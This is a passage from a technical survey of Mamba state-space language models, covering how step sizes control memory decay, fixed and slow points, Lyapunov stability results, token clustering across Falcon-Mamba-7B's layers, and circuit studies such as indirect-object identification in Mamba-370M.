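Here $x$ is the channel's current input, $b$ sets how strongly that input enters, and $a$ is a positive rate of decay. As in S4, Gu and Dao hold $x$ constant over the step size Δ, which gives the update from one token to the next:

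$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \left(1 - e^{-a\Delta_t}\right) m_t, \qquad m_t = \frac{b_t x_t}{a}$$

The state would settle at its resting value $m_t$ if the input never changed. Each token moves the state part of the way there, and the step size $\Delta_t$ determines how far. The layer computes both $b_t$ and $\Delta_t$ from its current input. The decay factor $e^{-a\Delta_t}$ stays between 0 and 1 because $a$ and $\Delta_t$ are both positive. The layer computes $a$ as the exponential of a learned number, and the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, keeps $\Delta_t$ positive.

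Applying the update $T$ times multiplies the old state by all the decay factors in turn, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

$$h_T = e^{-a(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T)}\, h_0 + \text{(what the } T \text{ tokens wrote)}$$

So the number of tokens affects how much memory fades only through the sum of their step sizes. Suppose that $a = 1$ and that a channel gives neutral tokens a step size of 0.001 and informative ones 0.1. A passage with 500 neutral and 5 informative tokens has a total step size of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, which leaves $e^{-1}$, or about 37 percent, of the old state. Ten informative tokens in a row would leave the same fraction, since their step sizes also add up to 1. In the first passage, the 500 neutral tokens displace as much of the old state as the 5 informative ones.

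These step sizes are the two ends of the range Gu and Dao use to initialize them, so they are plausible values, not measurements from a trained model. Gu and Dao also initialize a channel's 16 decay rates at $a = 1, 2, \dots, 16$. All 16 numbers in the channel's state share its step size, so by the time the slowest has decayed to 37 percent of its original value, the fastest has decayed to about a ten-millionth.

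Because the decay is diagonal, alternating two stable tokens cannot produce growth within a Mamba layer the way it did in the LSTM example. The decay still depends on context, as in the LSTM, because a layer's input includes the output of the layers below. The same word can therefore get different step sizes in different sentences. A lower layer can control how long a higher one retains information, much as unit 1150 controlled the grammatical-number units in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied. A layer cannot control its own memory in this way because its step size isn't computed from its state.

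Gu and Dao tested how much this flexibility is worth. In one task, a two-layer model had to memorize 16 tokens scattered at random among noise in a sequence of 4,096. With a fixed-decay S4 layer inside the Mamba block, accuracy was 56.4 percent, and with the selective layer it was 99.8 percent. On text, they trained models of about 350 million parameters and let different parts of the layer depend on the input:

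| What depends on the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.93 |
| Only what a token writes ($b$) | 10.15 |
| Only how the layer reads out its state | 9.98 |
| Only the step size | 9.81 |
| All three | 8.71 |

The step size is the most important of the three, as Gu and Dao say, but on its own it brings only about half of the total improvement. An account of Mamba's decay alone therefore leaves out much of what makes the model good at text. A larger state also helps much more when writing and reading depend on the input. Going from 1 number per channel to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when they did, and only from 9.88 to 9.81 when they didn't.

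### One state for each repeated token

Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for slow points by holding the input at zero. The equivalent for a language model is to feed it the same token repeatedly. Mamba's step sizes then stop varying, so the layer-by-layer argument for LRU stacks applies to it too. A short convolution before the recurrence mixes in the last few tokens, but after a few repetitions these are all the same. In the first layer, the distance between the state and its resting value shrinks by the factor $e^{-a\Delta}$ at each token, and the layers above settle in turn.

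The whole stack settles into one state that depends on the repeated token, not on anything before it. Mamba-2 also has an input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1, according to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), so the argument applies to it too.

A Mamba layer therefore cannot have saddles or separate stable states under the same constant input. It could still perform Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory task by using a large step size on the channel that stores a bit when a pulse for that bit arrives, and tiny step sizes the rest of the time. But a small error in the stored value would fade only as fast as the memory itself, whereas in a network with eight stable states the error dies out because the state returns to the nearest one. Higher layers can clean up the value they read, but they cannot repair the stored value.

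The fixed points are also unusually easy to compute. When a layer's input is constant, a formula gives its resting state, and its output then becomes the constant input to the next layer. One pass through the layers therefore gives a token's exact fixed point, with about as much computation as processing that token once. For a model with billions of parameters and a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, computing all the fixed points would take minutes on one graphics processor. Text almost never repeats one token for long, so the model would never reach most of these states.

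By contrast, there are far too many slow points. When the same token repeats, each entry of the state moves a fraction $1-e^{-a\Delta}$ of the way to its resting value at each step. With $a\Delta = 0.001$ and the usual cutoff of $10^{-8}$ on the squared movement, every state whose entries lie within about 0.1 of their resting values counts as a slow point. With $a\Delta = 0.00001$ that distance grows to 10, which may cover every state the model ever reaches. When a Mamba layer gives a neutral token tiny step sizes in every channel, every direction is slow, and a slow-point search returns a solid block of states instead of a line like the one in the sentiment networks.

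The one-state argument assumes continuity, as it does for an LRU stack, along with a few other things. One is that the repetition goes on long enough. Gu and Dao trained their language models on stretches of 2,048 tokens, and an entry with $a\Delta = 0.001$ still keeps 13 percent of its old value after that many repetitions. Slow entries may therefore not reach the single limiting state within a document.

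The decay factor must also stay below 1 in the computer's arithmetic. At 32-bit precision, a factor rounds to exactly 1 once $a\Delta$ falls below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, and that entry of the state never decays. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so even a decay factor of 0.999 rounds to 1. An implementation can avoid this by computing the decay factors at 32-bit precision.

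The most important assumption is that the tokens come from outside the model. When a model generates text, it reads its own output, so its state influences which token it reads next. Suppose that after many repetitions of "A" the most probable next token is "A", and that the same is true of "B". A model that always picks the most probable token then has at least two stable outcomes, depending on the prompt. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's LSTM ended in cycles when it ran on its own output. Generated text can also carry information that the state cannot hold reliably. Grazzi and colleagues proved that Mamba can't compute parity for strings of arbitrary length, but a model that writes "odd" or "even" after each bit needs only its last answer and the next bit.

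### Five million numbers

The largest model of the original Mamba family has 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers. Its residual stream, the per-token vector that the layers read from and add to, has 2,560 numbers. Gu and Dao fix the expansion factor at 2, so each layer has 5,120 channels, and they use 16 state numbers per channel. The state therefore contains

$$64 \times 5{,}120 \times 16 = 5{,}242{,}880$$

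numbers, about 2,000 times as many as the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues. This leaves out the few recent inputs per channel that the short convolution keeps.

The full recurrent Jacobian at one token would have 27.5 trillion entries. At the rate used for the LSTM, finding its eigenvalues would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or more than a year on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ a second. Most of this work is unnecessary because, when the text is given, the matrix is block triangular and the blocks on its diagonal are themselves diagonal, as in an LRU stack.

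| Part of the Jacobian at one token | Entries | Size at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 27.5 trillion | 110 TB |
| Effect of higher layers on lower ones (always zero) | 13.5 trillion | 54 TB |
| Effect of each layer on itself | 430 billion | 1.7 TB |
| The part of that effect that isn't zero | 5.2 million | 21 MB |
| Effect of lower layers on higher ones | 13.5 trillion | 54 TB |

The eigenvalues are the decay factors $e^{-a\Delta}$ that make up the 21 megabytes on the diagonal, so they need no separate computation. The rates $a$ are the same for every token, and only the 327,680 step sizes $\Delta$ change. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the step sizes take up 1.3 gigabytes. An analyst could save them to a laptop's disk and add them up to find how long each entry of the state holds its value in that document. This replaces the search for slow directions, which was the computationally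 demanding step in an LSTM.

The 54 terabytes below the diagonal are harder to avoid. They describe how one layer's memory changes what the layers above it store and how quickly those layers forget. This part of the matrix can be compressed, because a lower layer's state can reach a higher one only through the residual stream. Each of the 2,016 blocks is 81,920 entries wide but has at most 2,560 independent directions. A program can compute the effect of one chosen disturbance without forming any of the blocks, using roughly as much computation as processing the text again.

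Despite the size of the matrix, following any particular disturbance through a 2.8-billion-parameter model takes little compute. The difficulty is choosing which disturbances to follow. In the sentiment networks, researchers could follow the slow directions because there were only one or a few. In Mamba-2.8B, thousands or millions of entries may be slow during any given sentence.

### What the stability proof covers

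The most formal dynamical result about Mamba comes from work on numerical precision. The official implementation cautioned against training Mamba at reduced precision, since small rounding errors might build up in a recurrent model. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, asked whether this can happen exponentially. They used the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate per token at which a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks:

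$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \left\lVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \right\rVert$$

A positive exponent means that the difference grows exponentially, which is characteristic of chaos. For one Mamba layer, the derivatives are the diagonal decay matrices, so the logarithm of their product is a sum. The exponent is $-a$ times the average step size for the entry that decays most slowly, which expresses the decay of memory with the sum of step sizes as a rate per token. Since $-a$ is always negative and the step size is always positive, the exponent can't be positive. In the example with 505 tokens, it is $-1/505$, or about $-0.002$ per token.

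The theorem covers a single layer whose inputs and step sizes are given. It does not cover how a rounding error in a lower layer changes the inputs, and therefore the step sizes, of the layers above. The block-triangular argument covers the whole stack on a fixed text, as long as the effects between layers stay bounded. This guarantee does not extend to text that the model generates itself, because one changed token can change everything after it.

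The exponent is also non-positive for any weights, whether randomly initialized or trained, so the theorem explains why the architecture is stable but doesn't show what a model has learned. The theorem doesn't limit how close to zero training can push the exponent, so it sets no limit on how long a layer can remember.

Halloran and colleagues checked the practical consequences on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They ran each model at full precision and at two reduced precisions and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over prompts with 0, 1, 3 and 5 worked examples. They then fine-tuned models of up to about a billion parameters on instructions at reduced precision, training only small added matrices, and compared them with versions fully fine-tuned at 32-bit precision. Pythia is a family of transformers trained on the same text as Mamba, and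 OpenELM is another transformer family.

| Average change in accuracy (points) | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – |
| Pretrained, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | – |
| Fine-tuned, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Mamba was about as robust as the transformers before fine-tuning and somewhat more robust after it. One Mamba model and two Pythia models changed by more than a point in BF16 before fine-tuning, but no Mamba model did afterward.

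These results are useful for fine-tuning Mamba on a small graphics card, but they are weak evidence about its dynamics. Transformers have no recurrence in which errors could build up, yet their accuracy shifts by similar amounts, so most of the shift probably has other causes. MMLU questions have four options, and models this small generally score not far above guessing, so rounding errors can't lower their accuracy much. Halloran and colleagues didn't report how far the hidden states drifted apart, which would have tested the theorem more directly.

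### A score for each token's influence

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, used the decay factors to ask a question closer to language, namely which tokens influence the rest of the text most. Their Influence Score borrows from control theory, which studies how far an input can steer a system and how much of the system's state shows in its output. For one number in the state, let $b_k$ be the weight with which token $k$ enters and $c_j$ the weight with which the layer reads that number out at token $j$. In essence, the score of token $k$ is

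$$|b_k| \left( |c_k| + \sum_{j>k} |c_j| \, e^{-a(\Delta_{k+1} + \dots + \Delta_j)} \right)$$

summed over the 16 numbers and averaged over channels and layers. A single backward pass through the text computes it for every token. A token scores highly if it enters strongly, if the tokens after it have small step sizes, and if the layer goes on reading the entries that it changed.

Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to three pretrained models: Mamba-130M, Mamba-2.8B, and a second 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on SlimPajama, a filtered collection of text. The average score rose in that order on every kind of prompt. On reasoning prompts, for example, it was 127, 214 and 292. They interpret this as a sign of greater capacity and better training data, and propose that the score grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but two model sizes are too few to establish that relationship.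 The SlimPajama model also trained on twice as many tokens as the other two, so its higher score may not come from the quality of the data.

Comparing models has a more basic problem. If we double both the weights with which a layer reads out its state and the layer's direct path from input to output, then halve the output projection that comes next, the layer computes exactly the same function, but its scores double. The score therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide a scale between two sets of weights. This also affects the comparison of layers, in which the last third of the model scored 6 to 11 times as high as the first third. Comparisons between tokens within one layer don't have this problem.

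Mabrok and Zafari claim that Mamba has a strong recency bias, so users should put important instructions at the end of a prompt. In the SlimPajama model, prompts with the critical information at the end had an average score of 282, against 254 when it came at the beginning. But each figure is an average over all the tokens of the prompt and the generated text, so it doesn't show whether the critical tokens were the influential ones. The two sets of prompts also had different wording. The study also reports that generated tokens scored 75 to 97 percent as high as prompt tokens, which seems to conflict with a recency bias.

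That second result follows partly from the definition. The score adds up effects on all later tokens, and an early token has more of them. Some entries with small step sizes barely decay over the 20 to 40 tokens that the models generated, so their score mostly reflects how many tokens are left. As printed, the algorithm also uses the weight $b$ without the factor $1-e^{-a\Delta}$, which determines how much of a token the layer admits, so a token that the layer almost ignores can still score highly.

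The results for particular kinds of words are inconsistent. According to one passage of the study, content words such as nouns scored higher than function words in all three models, but according to the abstract, this was true only of the SlimPajama model. Typing errors raised the score by 6 percent in the smallest model, while various alterations to the text lowered the SlimPajama model's scores by 2 to 7 percent. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the smallest model's increase as confusion and the SlimPajama model's changes as robustness.

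None of the six experiments removed or altered a token's contribution to the state and measured the effect on the model's predictions. That test would show whether the score tracks influence at all. The score also follows a token through the memory of only one layer at a time. It leaves out the token's effects on the inputs and step sizes of later layers, which are a large part of how a selective model computes. Tracing predictions through Mamba with circuit methods did identify particular step sizes that matter (see the section on circuits).

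### What the state holds

The decay factors show how long the state keeps information, but not what information it keeps. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) examined the raw state of a pretrained Mamba-130M after whole sentences, averaging the 16 numbers in each channel into one. The averaged states were almost the same for every sentence, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 across 1,000 pairs, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. A sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement gave values that differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

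Wagh and Singh suggest that the state contracts over many tokens towards a direction set by the weights, because all inputs push it in roughly the same way. They did not test this by experiment, and contraction alone can't be the reason, because it erases the starting state but different sentences still write different information into the state. Padding is another possible explanation, and it would be easy to check. They allowed up to 128 tokens per input, and most of the test sentences were much shorter. If a repeated filler token made up the rest, and they took the state after the filler, the one-state argument predicts almost identical states whatever the sentence. Comparing the states at the last real word would settle the question.

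Training a model on data from a system with known hidden variables gives a better-controlled test of what the model's state holds. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) did this with the three-variable Lorenz system in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*. They trained models to predict the next value of one variable from noisy observations of that variable alone. Floris Takens proved that enough past values of one variable generally determine the full state of such a system, so a model that predicts well might reconstruct the two variables it never sees.

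They compared one-layer LRUs with one-layer transformers, training about 25 networks for each architecture at each of four sizes, from 10 to 100 dimensions. They then tried to recover the missing variables from the output of the recurrent or attention layer. Several results bear on dynamical analysis:

- The LRUs predicted slightly better, and at every stage of training their outputs also reflected the hidden variables more faithfully.
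- The LRUs had an advantage before any training, so part of the reconstruction comes from the architecture. The transformers started far behind and gradually caught up.
- Networks that allowed better recovery of the hidden variables also predicted better, with a correlation of 0.76 for a nonlinear decoder and 0.56 for a linear one.
- The LRUs squeezed the reconstruction into too few dimensions. By one measure of dimension, an example LRU scored 1.29 and an example transformer 2.47, against about 1.9 for the real system. The LRUs were also more sensitive to noise.

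This is close to the manifold analysis that worked on text classifiers, and it succeeded because there was a known answer to compare against. Nobody has a corresponding list of the variables behind a paragraph of English. Ostrow and colleagues left selective models for future work. Selective models could behave very differently, since Mamba's step sizes change how much each past input counts.

A brief search found no slow-point or manifold analysis of a pretrained Mamba model. The closest paper was *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), which proves where the vectors for individual tokens end up under a continuous-time version of the model and concludes that the first token attracts the later ones. However, time in that paper represents progress through the model's layers, not position in the text.

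## Treating Mamba's layers as time: Falcon-Mamba-7B

Some researchers apply dynamical systems theory to Mamba by treating its layers, rather than the tokens, as time. They hold the text fixed and follow each token's vector from one layer to the next. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* tests this kind of analysis on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model with 64 layers and 7.27 billion parameters. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in *Falcon Mamba*.

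### Two kinds of time

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, a study of transformers, call a path along the tokens horizontal and a path through the layers vertical. Everything in the previous sections was horizontal. The two kinds of analysis share a vocabulary, but the words refer to different things:

| | Along the tokens | Through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The hidden state | Each token's vector in the residual stream |
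| One step | Reading the next token | Passing through the next layer |
| Number of steps | Length of the text | 64 in Falcon-Mamba-7B |
| What stays the same | The weights | The text |
| What changes | The input | The weights |
| Fixed point | A memory that the next token leaves unchanged | A token vector that the next layer leaves unchanged |

The vertical view avoids the problem of a constantly changing input, because the whole text enters before the first layer. But every layer applies a different map. Results about long-run behavior also describe what happens as the model gets deeper, rather than as the text gets longer.

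### The flow equation

Within one layer, the recurrence can be unrolled so that each token's output is a weighted sum of that token and the ones before it. The weights are known as hidden attention, by analogy with a transformer's attention weights. In channel $d$, the weight that token $l$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

$$A_{d,lj} = \left(x_l^\top S x_j\right)\, \Delta_d(x_j)\, e^{-a_d\left(\Delta_d(x_{j+1}) + \dots + \Delta_d(x_l)\right)}$$

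The vectors $x_l$ and $x_j$ represent the two tokens. The input-output matrix $S$ combines the weights that write to the state with those that read from it, so $x_l^\top S x_j$ measures the match between what token $j$ wrote and what token $l$ reads. The step size $\Delta_d(x_j)$ sets how strongly token $j$ was written to the state, and the exponential is the fraction that remains after the tokens in between.

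Each layer adds its output to the token's vector. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* treats this addition as a small step in time. It also assumes that normalization keeps every vector at length 1, so the tokens move on a sphere:

$$\frac{dx_l}{dt} = P_{x_l}\Big(\sum_{j \le l} A_{lj}\, x_j\Big), \qquad P_x(y) = y - (x^\top y)\,x$$

The matrix $A_{lj}$ is diagonal, with one weight per channel, and $P_x$ removes the part of the update that would change the vector's length.

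Attention weights in a transformer are positive numbers that sum to 1, so each token moves towards a weighted average of the tokens it attends to. Mamba's weights can be negative and differ between channels, so an earlier token can push a later one away in some channels while pulling it closer in others. Proofs about attention rely on positive weights, so they don't carry over to Mamba.

### When each token is a single number

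Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, began with a simpler case, with one channel and no normalization. Each token is then one number, and the first token obeys

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \mu\, x_1^3\, \Delta(x_1)$$

where $\mu$ is the input-output matrix, here also a single number. They proved that all tokens shrink to zero if $\mu$ is negative and all grow without limit if it is positive. Growth is logarithmic if it makes the step sizes smaller, but if it makes them larger, a token reaches infinity at a finite depth.

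They then trained Mamba language models on WikiText-103 with different signs for the eigenvalues of the input-output matrix. Perplexity was 17.28 with only negative eigenvalues, 16.82 with a mixture and 16.66 with only positive ones. This order fits their expectation that shrinking tokens harm the model, but the gap is under 4 percent. If the tokens had collapsed to zero, prediction would have been impossible, so the rest of the network, including the normalization that the theory left out, evidently prevents the collapse.

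Their theory also implied that tokens grow at different rates, so they tried sorting image patches by a learned importance score before feeding them to an image classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 81.90 to 82.02 percent.

On the sphere, tokens can neither shrink nor grow, and only their directions matter.

### Where the first token goes

The first token sees only itself. If $y$ is its vector, each entry $y_i$ changes at the rate

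$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = (y^\top S y)\left(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta\right) y_i, \qquad \bar\Delta = \sum_k y_k^2\, \Delta_k$$

When $y^\top S y$ is positive, channels with an above-average step size grow and the others shrink. For example, if $y = (0.8, 0.6)$ and each channel's step size is $\ln(1 + e^{y_i})$, the step sizes are 1.17 and 1.04, with a weighted average of 1.12. The larger entry therefore grows and the smaller one shrinks until only one channel is left.

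The vector stops moving if $y^\top S y = 0$ or if all its non-zero channels have the same step size. A vector with a single non-zero entry always meets the second condition. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* proves that the channel with the largest starting entry wins, under two assumptions. The first is that $y^\top S y$ is positive for every non-zero vector $y$. The second is that each channel's step size depends only on its own entry, and the sign of that dependence matches the entry's starting sign. One set of weights can therefore satisfy the second assumption only for first tokens with one pattern of signs.

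In simulations with random weights, 94 of 100 first tokens ended in a single channel. In a simplified Mamba-2 with the same weights in every layer, most first tokens from 64 sequences also ended with one non-zero entry. That model had no convolution, input or output projections, or activation functions, so the result is stronger evidence for the flow equation than for how working language models behave.

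### Why later tokens follow

The main theorem assumes that all channels share one step-size vector and one decay rate, so the weights $A_{lj}$ become single numbers again, though they can still be negative. It also assumes that the weights are the same at every depth, that $S$ is symmetric and that $x_1^\top S x_1$ is positive. Under these conditions, each later token converges exponentially to $x_1$ or $-x_1$ from almost every starting position.

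The case of two tokens shows why. Let $f = x_1^\top x_2$ measure how well they line up, and let $g = x_2^\top S x_1$. With $c$ a positive number that depends on the step size,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = c\,g\,(1 - f^2), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = c\,g\left(x_1^\top S x_1 - f g\right)$$

If $g$ is positive, $f$ rises until the tokens point the same way, and if $g$ is negative, $f$ falls until they point in opposite directions. Because $x_1^\top S x_1$ is positive, the second equation pushes $g$ away from zero whenever $g$ gets close, so $g$ never changes sign. The same result holds for further tokens by induction. The exceptions are starting positions from which a token drifts to a direction where the pull vanishes, and these have probability zero.

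This result depends largely on the shared step size. With the same step size in every channel, the update favors no channel of the first token over another, so that token never moves. The others then converge to its starting direction. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves the corresponding result for attention when the value matrix, which transforms each token before the averaging, is the identity. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the Mamba paper, studies symmetric value matrices with distinct eigenvalues. If the largest eigenvalue is positive, the tokens gather at plus or minus its eigenvector, so the weights determine the direction and the first token has no special role.

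The two Mamba theorems also can't apply to the same model, because the one about the first token requires a different step-size vector for each channel and the one about later tokens requires the same vector for every channel. Only simulations support the combined account, in which the first token moves to a single channel and draws the later tokens after it.

### How far a trained model meets the assumptions

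Falcon-Mamba-7B satisfies few of the conditions of the main theorem:

| Assumption | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|
| The same weights at every depth | 64 layers with separate weights |
| One step-size vector for all channels | A separate one for each of 8,192 channels |
| One decay rate | 16 for each channel |
| Symmetric input-output matrix | Product of two separately trained matrices |
| Positive $x_1^\top S x_1$ | Possible, but it depends on the layer and the token |
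| Generic starting positions | Plausible |
| Only the recurrent layer, a residual connection and normalization | Also has projections, convolutions, activation functions and extra normalization inside the recurrent layer |

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* relaxes the first condition by letting the weights vary with depth, provided that they converge exponentially fast to limiting values. The limiting $S$ must also be positive definite, meaning that $y^\top S y$ is positive for every non-zero $y$. This is impossible in Falcon-Mamba-7B because its recurrent layers write and read through 16 state numbers per channel, which makes $S$ an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of rank at most 16. Its null space therefore has at least 8,176 dimensions, and $y^\top S y$ is zero for every $y$ in it. The theorem in which the first token goes to one channel has the same requirement.

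Weights that keep changing could also prevent clustering altogether. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this for attention with the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1 - x^2)\,(x - r(t))$$

which describes a ball on a hill whose top is at $r$. If the top stays still, the ball rolls to 1 or −1. If the top moves back and forth quickly enough, the ball stays somewhere in between. Separately trained layers could act like a moving hilltop.

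Even where the theorem holds, 64 layers may be too few for the tokens to get close to its limit. Suppose there are two tokens, $S$ is the identity, the decay rate is 1, and each layer counts as one unit of time. With a constant step size of 0.1, a token whose alignment with the first token starts at 0.1 needs about 47 layers to reach 0.99. With a constant step size of 0.001, it needs about 4,250. These step sizes are the ends of Gu and Dao's initial range, and the pull in a trained model could be quite different.

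Karagodin and colleagues report a similar difficulty with attention. They write that collapse to a single cluster is "seldom observed numerically". In their simulation of 200 tokens on a circle, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500. They consider these long-lived clusters more relevant to real networks than the final state.

A complete collapse can't happen in a working language model. The model predicts the next token from the normalized vector at the last layer, so if every such vector were $x_1$ or $-x_1$, the model could make only two different predictions across a whole document. At most, the theorem describes a tendency that the rest of the network has to counteract.

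### The test on Falcon-Mamba-7B

Transformers often give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* looked for the same pattern in Falcon-Mamba-7B's hidden attention, using 170 texts of 16 tokens each and 200 randomly sampled channels per layer. A channel counted as a sink if tokens' average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token scored higher than any other position. In maps of layers 1, 15, 46 and 60, the weights were fairly even in the early layers and concentrated on the first token in the later ones.

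This is evidence of an attention sink, but it doesn't test the theorem, which is about the directions of token vectors. The theorem's limit implies the opposite pattern of weights. Once all tokens point in the same direction, they have the same step size $\Delta$, and token $l$'s weight on an earlier token $j$ is proportional to $e^{-a\Delta(l-j)}$. The first token gets the smallest weight because it is the furthest back. With $a\Delta = 0.1$, the sixteenth token's weight on the first would be 22 percent of its weight on itself.

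Differences in step size are a more likely cause. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that Mamba's step sizes are unusually large at newlines and at the marker that opens a text. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, 29 percent of channels responded specifically to the opening marker. By the hidden-attention formula, a token with a large step size gets a large weight from later tokens as long as the tokens in between have small step sizes, even if the token vectors don't cluster.

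The Falcon-Mamba-7B test also doesn't separate the effect of being first from the effect of the particular token in that position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the two in transformers by swapping the opening marker with the sixteenth token. A sink formed at the marker's new position, and another remained at the start. Sinks can also depend on the training data. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a transformer trained on texts that always began with the marker had a sink score of about 91 percent with the marker and 0.05 percent without it. The flow equation doesn't represent this effect of training.

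The 0.3 threshold comes from work on transformers, where attention weights sum to 1. Mamba's hidden attention has no fixed scale, so part of the rise with depth could come from weights being larger overall. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between positions within a layer, which is the stronger result.

A researcher could easily test the theorem directly by recording the vectors of the 16 tokens after each layer and measuring the angle between each one and the first token's vector. If the angles moved towards 0 or 180 degrees with depth, the tokens would be clustering at least partly as the theorem predicts.

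### A larger network and a coarser claim

The classifier studies examined networks with a few hundred units and explained how they reached an answer, including the line attractor that stored the running score. Falcon-Mamba-7B is much larger, but the claim about it is much less specific. The theorem applies to almost any starting vectors and to any weights that meet its conditions, whether or not training produced them. It therefore can't explain what this model learned, or why it answers one question correctly and another wrongly.

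The theorem does explain why a deep stack of simplified Mamba layers tends to make tokens alike. This is useful for designing architectures, because tokens that become too similar lose information. But even the link between clustering and attention sinks is uncertain. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that transformers use the first token to avoid mixing the other tokens too much. If so, a strong sink would help keep the other tokens' vectors apart.

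## Circuits, probes and state readouts in Mamba models

Researchers have also studied Mamba with tools built for transformers. They usually start from one behavior, such as choosing the right name in a sentence, and look for the parts of the model responsible for it. This goal is much more specific than that of the work on the clustering theorem for Falcon-Mamba-7B, and the results can be compared with those from dynamical analysis.

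### Names in layer 39

The first attempts to apply transformer interpretability tools to Mamba date from 2024, soon after the model appeared. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau located and edited facts in Mamba with Rank One Model Editing, which replaces a stored fact by making a small change to one weight matrix. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose found that several other tools also carry over, including the tuned lens, which translates an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, and contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt. These studies showed that the tools work on a recurrent model, but they didn't aim to trace a whole computation.

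In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit in Mamba-370M, a 48-layer model. They gave it texts of the form "Then Ann, Bob and Cara went to the park. Cara and Ann gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Bob", the only name that appears once. The model got about 96 percent of these right.

To find which layers mattered, they ran the model on an altered text with a different answer, copied activations from that run into the run on the original text, and measured how much the answer changed. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effect. They then stopped every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens and restored the layers one at a time until accuracy was back to about 90 percent. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, but 82 percent of the sets did not include layer 0.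 Layer 0 therefore seems to process each token mostly separately.

In layer 39, the short convolution shifts each name forward by one position, so the name enters the recurrent state at the token after it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. They averaged the recurrent layer's input for each name over 50 to 100 texts, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model's output then favored the new name more than 95 percent of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where names occur for the second time, were not. An earlier layer must therefore have marked the repeated names.

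The state then held this information until the last token, where layer 39 wrote what the model needed for its answer. In these texts the first name comes about 16 tokens before the end, so a direction with a time constant of 16 tokens might be enough, and a search for directions that last hundreds of tokens would miss it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also plotted the step sizes to see when the layer added or removed information, but they learned little from the plots.

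The circuit is only partial. An automated method that scores every connection between layers found a subset that answered 85 percent of the texts correctly. Further pruning within the layers gave 88 percent on new texts. Scoring connections separately for each token still selected ones that carried names into each of the first 41 layers. It remained unclear what the layers before 39 do with the names and how the later layers turn the result into a word.

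Arora and colleagues (2025), cited in Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026), found that Mamba continues repeated patterns mainly through its short convolution, not through the selective SSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features with only a few active at a time, and found that Mamba's circuits for such patterns resembled those of transformers. Jiang's experiments suggest that the convolution's role depends on the task. Removing it from four-layer Mamba models lowered accuracy by 12.6 points when the models had to combine a series of permutations and by 6.8 points on parity, but made no significant difference when they had to track the depth of nested brackets.

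A dynamical analysis of Mamba has to include both the recurrent state and the last few inputs held by the convolution. The model carries those inputs forward too, and the decay factors don't describe them.

### A bottleneck in the step size

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for the layers that limit Mamba's performance. They split each layer's weights into pieces that the model uses sparsely and measured how the computation was spread over them. In Mamba-130M, layer 20 of 24 stood out, with an entropy (a measure of that spread) of 1.19, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21. Ablating it also changed the model's predictions far more than ablating either neighbor.

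The equivalent layers in two larger models were also late, at layer 40 of 48 in Mamba-370M and layer 41 of 48 in Mamba-790M. Layer 40 is next to layer 39, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in the same Mamba-370M model. This may be a coincidence because the two studies used different methods and texts, but it would be easy to test both layers on both sets of texts.

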